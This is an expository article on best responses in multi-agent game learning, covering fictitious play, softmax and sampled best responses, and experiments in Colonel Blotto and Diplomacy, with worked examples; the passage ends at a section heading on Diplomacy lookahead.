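# Why exact best responses can fail in large multi-agent games, and what approximate best responses change

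## What a best response is, and how learning by best responses works

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' fixed strategies. One simple way to compute good play is to give every player a starting strategy, replace each one with a best response to the rest, and repeat. George Brown published the best-known version, fictitious play, in 1951. Julia Robinson soon proved that the players' average strategies converge to optimal play in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts. Machine-learning descendants of the method helped to produce AlphaStar, which defeated professional players at StarCraft II, as Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) note in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*.

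Two-player contests of that kind are the easy case. With more players, or with very many actions, exact best responses can cycle, make every player completely predictable, or take too long to compute. Researchers have therefore tried various substitutes for the true maximiser, which are collectively called "approximate best responses".

### Games, strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. All players choose at once. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses rock-paper-scissors as its running example. Its two players have three actions each. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie. A player has a pure strategy if they always take the same action, and a mixed strategy if they choose at random with a fixed probability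 for each action.

Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Rock then has an average payoff of s − p, paper r − s, and scissors p − r. Neller and Lanctot's practice opponent plays (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so rock averages 0, paper 0.1 and scissors −0.1, and the best response is always to play paper. Some single action is always a best response, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixture does equally well only if two or more actions tie for the highest payoff, so there is usually only one best response.

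The best response changes completely across such a tie. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), it is paper with certainty. If the opponent shifts one percentage point from rock to paper, to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), it becomes scissors with certainty, although the payoffs at stake are about a hundredth of a point. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, list this sensitivity among the reasons economists have doubted fictitious play as a model of how people learn.

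The softmax response removes the jump. It gives every action some probability, and more to actions with higher payoffs:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/\tau}}$$

Here u(a) is the average payoff of action a against the opponents, and the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. (Many papers write the inverse, 1/τ, as λ or β.) At τ = 1 the one-point shift above barely moves the response, from about (33.3%, 33.7%, 33.0%) to (33.0%, 33.3%, 33.7%). At τ = 0.01 the same shift moves it from (24%, 67%, 9%) to (9%, 24%, 67%), which is much closer to the jump an exact best response makes. As τ goes to 0 the softmax response becomes an exact best response, and as τ grows it approaches a uniform random choice.

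Hofbauer and Sandholm describe two ways to derive this formula. In one, the player maximises average payoff plus a bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy −Σ P(a) ln P(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In the other, random shocks from a particular distribution are added to the payoffs before each choice, and the player takes the action with the highest resulting payoff. The softmax response is therefore an exact best response in a slightly different game.

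### Equilibria, and the distance to them

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Every action then earns 0 on average, so players have no reason to leave the equilibrium but also no reason to stay, since "always rock" is as good a best response to a uniform opponent as the equilibrium mixture. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) identify a basic difficulty in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, which is that something other than payoff maximisation has to bring players to the exact proportions of a mixed equilibrium.

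NashConv measures how far a set of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, so it is 0 exactly at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2. If one player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the other plays uniformly, only the second can gain, by 0.1, so NashConv is 0.1. The exploitability of a single strategy is how much an opponent trained specifically against it can gain, which is also 0.1 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

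In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player's strategy is the softmax response to the others' strategies. In standard rock-paper-scissors, the uniform pair is a QRE at every temperature τ, because the game's symmetry makes all payoffs against it equal. If rock wins 2 points from scissors instead of 1, the Nash equilibrium becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), while the QRE at τ = 1 is roughly (0.37, 0.39, 0.24). Paper earns about 0.13 against the QRE mixture, so NashConv is about 0.27. Players who settle at a QRE are therefore generally some distance from Nash, and that distance shrinks to zero as τ goes to 0.

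Regret is how much more a player would have earned over a sequence of rounds by playing the best single action throughout. In Neller and Lanctot's example, a player loses twice, first with rock against paper and then with scissors against rock, for a total of −2. Playing paper in both rounds would have tied once and won once, for a total of +1. The regret is 3, or 1.5 per round.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a looser notion than Nash equilibrium and describes joint play. Suppose a coordinator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and plays it on everyone's behalf. The distribution is a CCE if no player would do better by opting out in advance and committing to one fixed action. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of a coordinator who picks rock-rock, paper-paper or scissors-scissors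 with equal probability. Both players earn 0, and a player who switched to any fixed action would also earn 0 on average. This is a CCE but not a Nash equilibrium, because two players who randomise independently cannot always tie.

CCEDist, the matching distance, adds up what each player could gain by committing to a fixed action, counting a negative gain as 0. Suppose the coordinator always lets player 1 win, drawing evenly from paper-rock, scissors-paper and rock-scissors. Player 2 averages −1 and could raise that to 0 by committing to any action. Player 1 would do worse by committing and so contributes 0, which makes CCEDist 1.

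If every round's joint play is weighted equally, the most a player could gain by committing to one action is that player's average regret per round. In the two-round example, CCEDist is 1.5, all of it from the loser. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states the two-player result as a theorem: average joint play is a CCE up to an error equal to regret divided by the number of rounds. A method with low regret therefore gets close to a CCE, even in games where it doesn't get close to any Nash equilibrium.

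### Three update rules, run by hand

Write $\pi_i^t$ for player i's strategy in round t, $\bar\pi_i^t$ for the average of that player's strategies up to round t, and the subscript −i for everyone except i. In iterated best response (IBR), each player answers the others' latest strategies:

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = BR_i(\pi_{-i}^t)$$

In fictitious play (FP), each player answers the others' averages, and the averages are the output:

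$$\pi_i^{t+1} = BR_i(\bar\pi_{-i}^t), \qquad \bar\pi_i^{t+1} = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{t+1}\Big)\bar\pi_i^t + \tfrac{1}{t+1}\,\pi_i^{t+1}$$

The newest response enters with weight 1/(t+1), so later rounds move the average less. Stochastic fictitious play (SFP) follows the same procedure but replaces BR with a softmax response. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) presents this as a one-symbol change.

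The table shows all three on rock-paper-scissors. Both players start with rock, and exact ties are broken in the order rock, paper, scissors. The two players face the same situation, so they do the same thing in every round. SFP uses τ = 1 and averages the probabilities rather than actions sampled from them.

| Round | IBR plays | FP plays | NashConv of FP average | SFP plays (rock / paper / scissors) | NashConv of SFP average |
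|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 2.00 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1.00 | 24 / 67 / 9% | 1.15 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 0.67 | 23 / 54 / 23% | 0.77 |
| 4 | rock | paper | 1.00 | 24 / 47 / 29% | 0.55 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 0.80 | 25 / 43 / 32% | 0.41 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 0.67 | 26 / 40 / 34% | 0.32 |

IBR repeats the same three steps forever. Its strategies are pure in every round, so each player can always gain 1 by switching, and NashConv stays at 2.

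In the FP column, the average before round 3 is half rock and half paper. Against it, paper earns 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so both players repeat paper. Before round 4 the average is one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors now tie at 1/3, and the tie rule picks paper, which raises NashConv back to 1. Both players switch to scissors in round 5. Their runs keep getting longer, with one rock, three papers, five scissors and then seven rocks. Neither player ever randomises, but the averages approach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after 16 rounds NashConv is 0.375. Cloud and colleagues plot the first 50 rounds of this game with the same tie rule, and the averages spiral slowly in towards the equilibrium.

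Under SFP, the players' actual strategies move towards the equilibrium, not only their averages. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, count this as an advantage over FP, because if beliefs about the opponent converge, so does play. However, the faster fall of NashConv in the last column somewhat overstates SFP's advantage, because here the QRE and the Nash equilibrium coincide. In the variant where rock takes 2 points from scissors, SFP's NashConv at τ = 1 would level off near 0.27, and FP's would slowly fall below that.

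### What many players change

A game with n players and m actions per player has m^n combinations of actions. Each combination gives every player a payoff, so the game has n·m^n payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors has 18. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Savani and colleagues, 2022) studies games with seven players and 21 actions each, which have about 1.8 billion combinations and 12.6 billion payoffs.

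Adding players to a game increases the computation needed to solve it far more than adding actions does. Gemp and colleagues mention a two-player game with 888 actions per player that arose in training AlphaStar. It has about 1.6 million payoffs, and current solvers can solve it in seconds. With seven players and the same 888 actions each, there are around 3 × 10²¹ payoffs, and they estimate that a naive solution would take longer than the current age of the universe.

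Computing an exact best response becomes slow when there are many players. To find the expected payoff of one action against six opponents who each mix over 21 actions, a computer has to average over 21⁶, or about 86 million, combinations. It must repeat this for each of the player's 21 actions, for all seven players, in every round. A general game has no structure that avoids this, but some games do. If each payoff is a sum of separate two-player contests, for instance, a game with n players and m actions each can be described by n(n−1)m² numbers, which is only 18,522 in the seven-player case.

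With three or more players, there is also more than one way to average past play. In the table above, each FP player's record after six rounds is 1/6 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/3 scissors. A third player could bet, at even odds, on whether the first two will tie. They have tied in all six rounds, so the best response to the average of their *joint* play is to bet on a tie. If the third player instead averages each opponent's play separately and multiplies the averages as though the two chose independently, a tie has probability 1/36 + 9/36 + 4/36, about 39%. The best response is then to bet against a tie, which loses every round as long as the other two keep making the same move.

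Fudenberg and Kreps make the same point with a different three-player game, and they find it unnatural to assume that a player would ignore such an obvious correlation. Still, FP is commonly defined by multiplying the separate averages. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses that product in the many-player best response, and *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games* (2015) describes FP players as naively assuming that their opponents act independently. With three or more players, FP is in effect two algorithms, and an experimental result may depend on which one the researchers ran.

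With two players, each side has a single opponent, so both versions give the same responses. The choice still affects how one judges the outcome. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a game with actions A and B in which both players get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. From certain starting beliefs, two FP players choose A together, then B together, and keep alternating forever. After any even number of rounds, each player's average strategy is half A and half B. That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so NashConv is 0. But neither player has earned anything, and either could have averaged 0.5 by sticking to one action. The joint average has a CCEDist of 1, so it is not even a CCE.

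### Four departures from the exact best response

Researchers depart from the exact best response in four main ways, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

*Softened responses* replace the maximum with a softmax. The player still weighs every action against a full description of the opponents, so softening does not reduce the computation. The response becomes smooth, and learning can settle at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) instead of a Nash equilibrium.

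*Sampled responses* reduce the computation. In a sampled best response (SBR), the player draws C candidate actions, tests them against B random combinations of the opponents' actions, and keeps the best. Sampling also makes the response random without a temperature. Against the (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) opponent, a player who tests all three actions against a single draw of the opponent's action plays paper 40% of the time, and rock and scissors 30% each.

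That randomness can lead a player to the wrong action. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, one action always pays 0, and each of two others pays 1 or −2 depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes. The safe action is best on average, because the risky ones average −0.5. But a player who best-responds to a single sampled opponent action never chooses it, because one of the risky actions always pays 1 against that sample. A softmax response at τ = 1 to the same sample picks the safe action about 26% of the time, so softening the response can reduce some of the error that sampling causes.

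*Better or trained responses* need not reach the maximum payoff. A better response is any change of action that raises the player's payoff. For example, a player who switches from scissors to rock against (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) raises their payoff from −0.1 to 0, although paper would earn more. Large games that unfold over many moves have too many strategies to list and compare, so researchers use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, against the current opponents. The result is an improvement of unknown quality. The theory allows for some of this. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes weakened fictitious play, in which responses need only get better as learning goes on.

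*Random order of moving* keeps best responses exact but changes who responds when. In the game with actions A and B, two players who start at A and update simultaneously both switch to B, then both switch back, forever. If only one of them moves, their actions differ, which is a Nash equilibrium, so they stop. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near potential games*, study better-response learning in which players move one at a time, in a fixed or random order. But in rock-paper-scissors, players who answer each other with single actions never settle, whoever goes first, because the game has no pure equilibrium.

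Averaging over time can be combined with any of the four. It changes what players respond to and what the experimenter reports, but not how a player computes the response. FP adds averaging to IBR, and SFP adds softening to FP. So if SFP does better than IBR, that result alone does not show whether the averaging or the softening was responsible.

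## Colonel Blotto: exact, softmax and sampled best responses compared

In Colonel Blotto, players divide a fixed budget among several simultaneous contests. Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, and researchers have since used it to model elections and security, among other things (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026, *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*). Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) used it for the most direct comparison of exact, softmax and sampled best responses, in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. They needed a best response that would work in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game far too large for exact calculation. They also tested it on small versions of Blotto, where they could compute true best responses and measure the exact distance to equilibrium.

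### Rules and sizes

Each player has the same number of coins, and all players divide their coins among several fields at the same time. The allocation [7, 2, 1] puts seven coins on the first field, two on the second and one on the third. The player with the most coins on a field wins it, and nobody wins it if there is a tie for the most. Whoever wins the most fields gets 1 (joint winners share it), the losers share −1, and everyone gets 0 if all players tie. The two-player game is therefore zero-sum.

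The number of ways to place c coins on f fields is the binomial coefficient "c + f − 1 choose f − 1". For ten coins on three fields that is (12 × 11)/2 = 66. The number of allocations grows quickly with the number of fields. Anthony and colleagues used eight versions:

| Players | Coins | Fields | Allocations per player | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 496 | 246,016 |
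| 2 | 15 | 4 | 816 | 665,856 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 287,496 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 4,100,625 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 17,210,368 |

### Exact best responses that never settle

Suppose a player always plays the same allocation [x, y, z] of ten coins across three fields, ordered so that z is the largest pile. Since z is at least four, an opponent can copy the allocation but move one coin from the largest pile to each of the other two. This gives [x+1, y+1, z−2], which wins two of the three fields. For example, [2, 3, 5] beats [1, 2, 7]. Every fixed allocation loses to some other one, so the two-player game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

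That is why iterated best response (IBR) fails here. In every round after the first, each player has a single allocation. If the two allocations tie, each player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by switching. If one wins, the loser could raise theirs from −1 to 1. Either way, NashConv is 2, the largest value it can take in this game. In Anthony and colleagues' two-player experiment, IBR was fully exploitable in every round.

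Playing at random does much better than exact IBR. A player who picks uniformly among the 66 allocations loses at most 0.32 per game on average, to an opponent who plays [4, 3, 3], so NashConv is 0.64 when both players pick this way. Beating exact IBR in two-player Blotto is therefore an easy test for a learning method.

Anthony and colleagues also tried a version of IBR that mixes evenly over all the allocations that tie for best. If two players both start at [4, 3, 3], twelve allocations beat it, among them [5, 4, 1], [2, 4, 4] and [0, 5, 5], so each player next plays each of the twelve with probability 1/12. The best reply to that mixture earns only 5/12 on average, and NashConv falls from 2 to 0.83. But [0, 5, 5] is the only allocation that earns that much, so both players choose it with certainty in the next round, and NashConv returns to 2. Similarly, in the experiments, IBR with ties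 mixed found some strategies that were not fully exploitable, but NashConv did not go down over time.

With three players the IBR curves looked much the same, but the reason is less clear-cut because the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. If each player puts all ten coins on a different field, each wins one field and everyone gets 0. No player can do better by switching, because winning a second field would take eleven coins. Gemp and colleagues found similar equilibria in the four-player game with ten coins and three fields, where two players put everything on the same field and the other two each take one of the remaining fields.

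So a deterministic strategy is not always beatable in many-player Blotto. The [x+1, y+1, z−2] reply works against one opponent, or against several who all play the same allocation. Three players who start from the same strategy and break ties the same way do stay identical forever, and each could gain 1 by deviating, so NashConv is 3. Players who updated one at a time might find a pure equilibrium, but Anthony and colleagues did not test this.

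### Fictitious play, with and without softmax

Fictitious play (FP) adds averaging over time to IBR's exact responses. That was enough to make NashConv fall steadily in the two-player game, as Robinson's theorem guarantees. NashConv also fell in the three-player game, where no theorem guarantees it.

Anthony and colleagues then replaced the exact response with a softmax at temperatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 (written as λ = 1, 10 and 100). Stochastic fictitious play (SFP) improved quickly, then plateaued at a level that depended on the temperature. In both the two-player and three-player games, it reached that level much earlier than FP did.

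The plateau exists because softmax players settle at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), where they keep playing allocations they ought to drop. For example, [10, 0, 0] can never win a two-player game, since it takes at most one field. Against an opponent who plays at random, it earns −0.68 on average, exactly 1 less than the 0.32 that [4, 3, 3] earns. Facing this opponent, a softmax player at τ = 1 therefore chooses [10, 0, 0] about 37% as often as [4, 3, 3], because e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. At τ = 0.1 the player chooses it about once for every 22,000 plays of [4, 3, 3], and at τ = 0.01 practically never.

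A short calculation bounds the damage. The entropy of a choice among m actions lies between 0 and ln m, so the softmax player's bonus for randomness can never make it worth giving up more than τ ln m of payoff:

$$\max_a u(a) - u(\pi) \le \tau \ln m$$

With 66 allocations, ln m is about 4.19, so NashConv for two players at a QRE is at most 0.84 at τ = 0.1 and 0.084 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 1 the bound is 8.4, which is uninformative because NashConv cannot exceed 2. The same quantity τ ln m appears in a theorem by Anthony and colleagues on how close SFP comes to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with many players.

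A low temperature was the obvious choice for two players, but with three players SFP at τ = 0.01 became unstable late in the run. Anthony and colleagues do not give a cause, but one possibility is that a softmax at τ = 0.01 is nearly an exact best response. A payoff difference of 0.01 makes one action 2.7 times as likely as another, so small changes in the averages can produce large swings in play.

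These runs multiplied the players' separate averages. Anthony and colleagues repeated the three-player experiment with the joint history of play instead and saw little difference. Lower temperatures again gave lower plateaus, and the instability at τ = 0.01 reappeared. When they measured the same game with CCEDist, SFP stayed close to its lower bound.

The smooth three-player curves were also partly luck. Anthony and colleagues ran FP and SFP from the same ten random starting points, and results varied a good deal between them. Both methods had trouble reducing NashConv, SFP more than FP. But in two of the ten runs, FP got stuck early at high values of both NashConv and CCEDist. All ten SFP runs ended near the expected CCEDist plateau, without late instability. In three-player Blotto, then, SFP is more dependable for finding a CCE and FP often does better for finding a Nash equilibrium, though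 ten starts in one game is thin evidence for either claim.

A plateau comes from keeping the temperature fixed, not from randomness itself. Gemp and colleagues begin with a very high temperature, find the QRE there, halve the temperature, and continue from that point. Under suitable conditions, this path of QREs leads to a Nash equilibrium. In four-player Blotto with ten coins and three fields, their method took about three minutes to get below a NashConv of 0.066, while an existing solver took 101 minutes to reach that level. The method uses gradient descent on NashConv rather than repeated best responses, so it doesn't directly fix SFP, but it shows that softening need not leave a permanent error.

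Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, get a similar effect within SFP. Their players use the softmax response in its random-shock form, but add the noise to the total payoff each action would have earned so far. The totals grow every round while the noise stays the same size, so the temperature relative to average payoffs shrinks like 1/t.

In two-player zero-sum games, the number of rounds FP needs to reach a given NashConv when noise is added to the payoffs provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Exact FP needs at least as many rounds as there are actions in some of these games. For Blotto's payoffs, the formula shows that about 2,400 rounds are enough to reach a NashConv of 0.2 with probability at least one half when each player has 66 allocations, and about 3,600 when each has 3,003. However, Dziwoki and Horčík found no speed-up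 from the noise in random games, and adding noise to every action's payoff still means going through every action.

### How a sampled best response works

A sampled best response (SBR) reduces the computation in each round by trying only a few actions against a few samples of the opponents' play. Swenson, Kar and Xavier had already proposed a sampled best-response rule to reduce the computation FP needs in games with many players, in *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play in a Distributed Setting*.

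The version of Anthony and colleagues needs a base policy, which describes how the opponents play, a candidate policy, which suggests actions to try, and a value function, which scores the result. For one player it then goes as follows:

1. Draw B combinations of the opponents' actions from the base policy. These are the base profiles.
2. Draw C actions for the player from the candidate policy.
3. For each candidate, average the value of playing it against the B base profiles.
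4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

All the candidates face the same base profiles, so none looks good just because it met weak opponents. In a long game like Diplomacy, SBR also approximates payoffs by looking only one turn ahead and using a trained network to estimate the value of the resulting position. Blotto ends after one turn and has exact payoffs, so sampling is the only approximation.

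In this example of the two-player game with ten coins and three fields, the opponent mixes evenly over the twelve allocations that beat [4, 3, 3]. One draw with B = 2 and C = 3 gives the base profiles [5, 4, 1] and [6, 0, 4].

| Candidate | Against [5, 4, 1] | Against [6, 0, 4] | SBR's estimate | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 6] | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| [6, 1, 3] | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
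| [4, 2, 4] | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.58 |

SBR plays [6, 1, 3], which loses on average. The true best response, [0, 5, 5], was not among the candidates, so SBR could not have chosen it however many base profiles it used. Sampling more candidates would help with this. SBR also missed the best of its candidates, [2, 2, 6], because the two base profiles gave a misleading ranking, and more base profiles would make that error less likely.

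### Speed against accuracy

Anthony and colleagues used SBR in FP. Each round, the average includes every player's sampled response instead of the exact one. The base policy is the average so far, and the candidates are drawn uniformly from all allocations. They compared this with exact FP in the four larger two-player games, with B = 10 and C = 50, and plotted NashConv against elapsed time.

FP with SBR had a usable policy within milliseconds, thousands of times earlier than exact FP completed its first step. It also reached a NashConv of about 0.2 faster than exact FP, by a factor of 1,203 with 496 allocations per player, 1,421 with 816, 2,400 with 1,001 and 2,834 with 3,003. In the largest game, FP with SBR took one second to reach an accuracy that took exact FP more than three hours.

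Two players who choose at random have a NashConv of 0.67 in the smallest of these four games, so a value of 0.2 is a clear improvement on random play but still some way from equilibrium. FP with SBR levelled off before reaching equilibrium, and exact FP, which kept improving, eventually overtook it. The reason for the plateau is much the same as for SFP. With B fixed, the players keep responding to small samples of the average rather than to the average itself, and the resulting errors do not vanish with more rounds.

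However, the speed factors depend on how one programs the exact method. An allocation's payoff against the opponent's average is its total payoff against the opponent's past actions divided by the number of rounds, so a program can keep a running total for each allocation and update it every round. In the largest two-player game, this takes 3,003 payoffs per player per round, compared with 500 for SBR with B = 10 and C = 50. That sixfold difference alone would not explain factors in the thousands. Exact FP in these experiments probably recalculated payoffs against the whole average each round, which takes nine million payoffs. Anthony and colleagues do not report timings for the version with running totals, but SBR would probably have a much smaller lead over it.

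Some versions of Blotto don't require listing every allocation. Pollatos and Kontogiannis study the classical form, where each field has a value and a player's payoff is the sum over fields. A computer can then find an exact best response field by field, tracking only the coins left. Efficient algorithms also exist for finding Nash equilibria of the two-player zero-sum version, even though the number of allocations can be exponentially large. Randomised responses take little computation there too. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) describes earlier work on sampling approximately from a softmax over past payoffs without going through every allocation.

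The game Anthony and colleagues used does not split up in this way, because the outcome depends on who wins the most fields, and that depends on all the fields together. SBR does not use the game's structure, so it can also be applied to games that have none to exploit. Structure also becomes less useful with more players. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium in the classical form of the game is PPAD-hard with just five players, if players value fields differently and tied players split a field. It is therefore at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which no efficient method is known.

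Anthony and colleagues measured CCEDist with three, four and five players, using B = 10 and C = 25. Exact FP caught up with FP with SBR in the three-player game. With four players, it had not caught up after more than 25,000 seconds, about seven hours. With five players, it took more than 10,000 seconds to catch up. In every case, FP with SBR reached the accuracy used for the comparison in at most one second.

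### What B and C do

With B = 4, the CCEDist of FP with SBR levelled off early and far from equilibrium, and values of B below 4 gave similar curves. Raising B to 32 or 64 clearly lowered the plateau.

The effect of C depends on B. With few base profiles, two to four candidates worked best. The average of four payoffs is a poor estimate, and comparing more such estimates makes it more likely that the highest belongs to a lucky candidate rather than a good one. With many base profiles the estimates are better, and more candidates helped a lot. With B = 64 and C = 64, FP with SBR reduced CCEDist to 0.3 or less in the four- and five-player games. Exact FP was still more than three times further away after six hours.

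At C = 1, SBR with uniform candidates is random play because there is only one action to choose from, so these runs can serve as a control. Two to four candidates beat one even at low B, so the benefit does not come from randomness alone. The players also have to prefer better actions to worse ones.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), one reviewer asked what guarantees that SBR returns something close to a best response. No fixed B guarantees this. Gemp and colleagues give an example in which a player who responds to one sample never picks the best action, and it extends to any number of samples. In the extended version, the opponent chooses uniformly among B + 1 actions. The player has one safe action, which always pays 0, and B + 1 risky ones. Risky action k pays 1 unless the opponent chooses action k, in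 which case it pays −(B + 1).

Each risky action then has a negative average payoff, −1/(B + 1), so the safe action is the best response. But B samples always miss at least one of the B + 1 opponent actions, and the risky action that loses only to a missing action scores 1 against every sample. If SBR has all the actions as candidates, it therefore never plays the safe one. For B = 2, each risky action scores 1, 1 or −3 with equal probability, an average of −1/3, and SBR always chooses one of them. More candidates make this failure worse, which is consistent with the runs at low B.

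### Sampled responses without averaging over time

FP with SBR still averages over all past rounds. Anthony and colleagues next tested a method closer to the one they would use in Diplomacy, where a neural network learns to imitate the responses. Instead of training a network, they drew 1,000 joint actions using SBR each round and used their distribution as that round's policy. This is the best that a network trained on 1,000 examples could do.

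In one set of runs, the base profiles came from a randomly chosen past round, which approximates FP. These runs reached their plateaus faster than FP with SBR had, mostly within 60 to 100 seconds, probably because each round supplied 1,000 draws instead of one. Raising B again lowered the plateau. More candidates now generally helped even at low B, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Anthony and colleagues suggest that when only 1,000 samples represent a mixed strategy, the coarseness of the sample may matter more than errors in picking the maximum.

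The source of the candidates also affected CCEDist. With B = 2, C = 16 and more than 50,000 seconds of computing, candidates drawn from a random past policy clearly gave the lowest CCEDist, followed by mixtures that took half the candidates from the initial uniform policy.

In another set of runs, the base profiles came only from the latest round, which amounts to IBR with a sampled response in place of an exact one. This is the most interesting case because IBR with exact responses had failed completely. The plateaus were generally higher than in the runs with past opponents, and Anthony and colleagues plotted them on an axis that runs to 2 rather than 0.8. No candidate source was best in all three games, but when half the candidates came from the initial policy and half from the latest, the results matched those with past opponents in two of the three. Anthony and colleagues call the plateaus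 comparable to those of FP with SBR and conclude that sampling can dramatically improve IBR.

The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on an uneven comparison. Exact IBR stores one action per player, whereas iterated SBR stores a distribution over 1,000 draws. Under iterated SBR, each player therefore faces a mixed opponent, and each player's own strategy is hard to exploit because it is mixed. The random-play figure for the two-player game shows that mixing alone removes most of the exploitability of a deterministic strategy. Iterated SBR is thus a form of averaging, over draws within a round instead of over rounds.

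Anthony and colleagues also use different measures for the two methods, with NashConv describing the failure of exact IBR and CCEDist the plateaus of iterated SBR. The two measures are equal if players randomise independently, because no player can then do worse by switching to their best fixed action. If the players' choices are correlated, CCEDist can be low while NashConv is high. Anthony and colleagues report no NashConv for the iterated runs.

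The Blotto experiments ran iterated SBR only with three, four and five players. The proof that a deterministic strategy always loses covers two players, or several opponents who play alike. Iterated SBR was therefore not tested in the two-player game, the one setting where exact IBR provably cannot work and where NashConv would be the natural measure. That test would take little compute, since the two-player game has only 4,356 action combinations.

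### Which ingredient makes the difference

In two-player Blotto, FP makes steady progress and IBR makes none. The two methods differ only in that FP averages over time, so averaging is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Exact best responses do no harm in this setting as long as a player does not rely entirely on the newest one.

Without averaging over time, randomness helps only if there is enough of it. IBR that mixes over tied best responses is random only when there are ties, and [0, 5, 5] shows how quickly it returns to a single allocation. Iterated SBR stays random in every round. The comparison lacks iterated *softmax* in the same games, which would show whether the gain comes from SBR in particular or from any response that stays spread out. The evidence from SFP covers only randomness added to averaging, where it brings speed but also a plateau.

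Restricting the candidates in SBR is largely another way of adding randomness, not a separate third ingredient. Suppose the player has unlimited base profiles, and so ranks every candidate perfectly, and draws 16 of the 66 allocations uniformly, with repeats allowed. SBR then plays the best allocation it drew. If no two allocations tie, this is the best of all 66 only 22% of the time, the second-best 17% of the time, and one of the top ten 93% of the time. The result is a mixed response much like a softmax, except that the probabilities depend on the allocations' ranks and not on the size of the payoff gaps. The number of candidates, C, plays the role of the temperature. One candidate gives random play, and as C grows the response approaches the exact maximum.

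Uniform candidates work reasonably well in Blotto because many allocations are good. Anthony and colleagues note that its Nash equilibria tend to put weight on a substantial share of all allocations. In Diplomacy many actions are weak, so 16 uniform draws would usually contain nothing worth playing, and a good candidate policy becomes far more important. The Blotto results also suggested that SBR needs larger samples than were practical in Diplomacy. The NeurIPS reviewer read them as showing that SBR got close to equilibrium only with B = 64 and C of at least 16, and noted that the Diplomacy agents trained with B = 2 and C = 16.

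## Diplomacy: sampled best responses in a seven-player game

In Diplomacy, a board game set in early twentieth-century Europe, seven players compete for territory, and a player can rarely win without help from another. Anthony and colleagues designed sampled best response (SBR) for this game. Other researchers have since replaced SBR with other approximations, and the best agents now play about as well as human experts.

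### The game and its size

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four units each, build more as they capture centres, and win by holding 18. Each turn, all players write orders for all their units and then reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a province, so an attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defence.

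Suppose France moves an army from Paris to Burgundy while Germany moves one there from Munich. The two armies have equal strength, so neither gets in. If France's army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont in the same turn, the Marseille army can no longer give support, and again neither army gets in. The value of France's orders therefore depends on what Germany and Italy do that turn, and opponents who can predict France's orders can easily block them.

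In the original game, players negotiate before each turn. Most AI research uses the "no-press" variant, where they cannot talk, and the results below are for that variant unless otherwise noted.

On the first turn, 22 units have about ten legal orders each, or roughly 10²² combinations. Anthony and colleagues estimate from human games that a turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations, with a median of about 10⁴⁶. Late in the game, a single player may have 17 units with around 26 legal orders each, or about 10²⁴ actions. Computing an exact best response would require comparing all of these against the other six players' possible orders and planning the rest of the game.

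### One turn of lookahead

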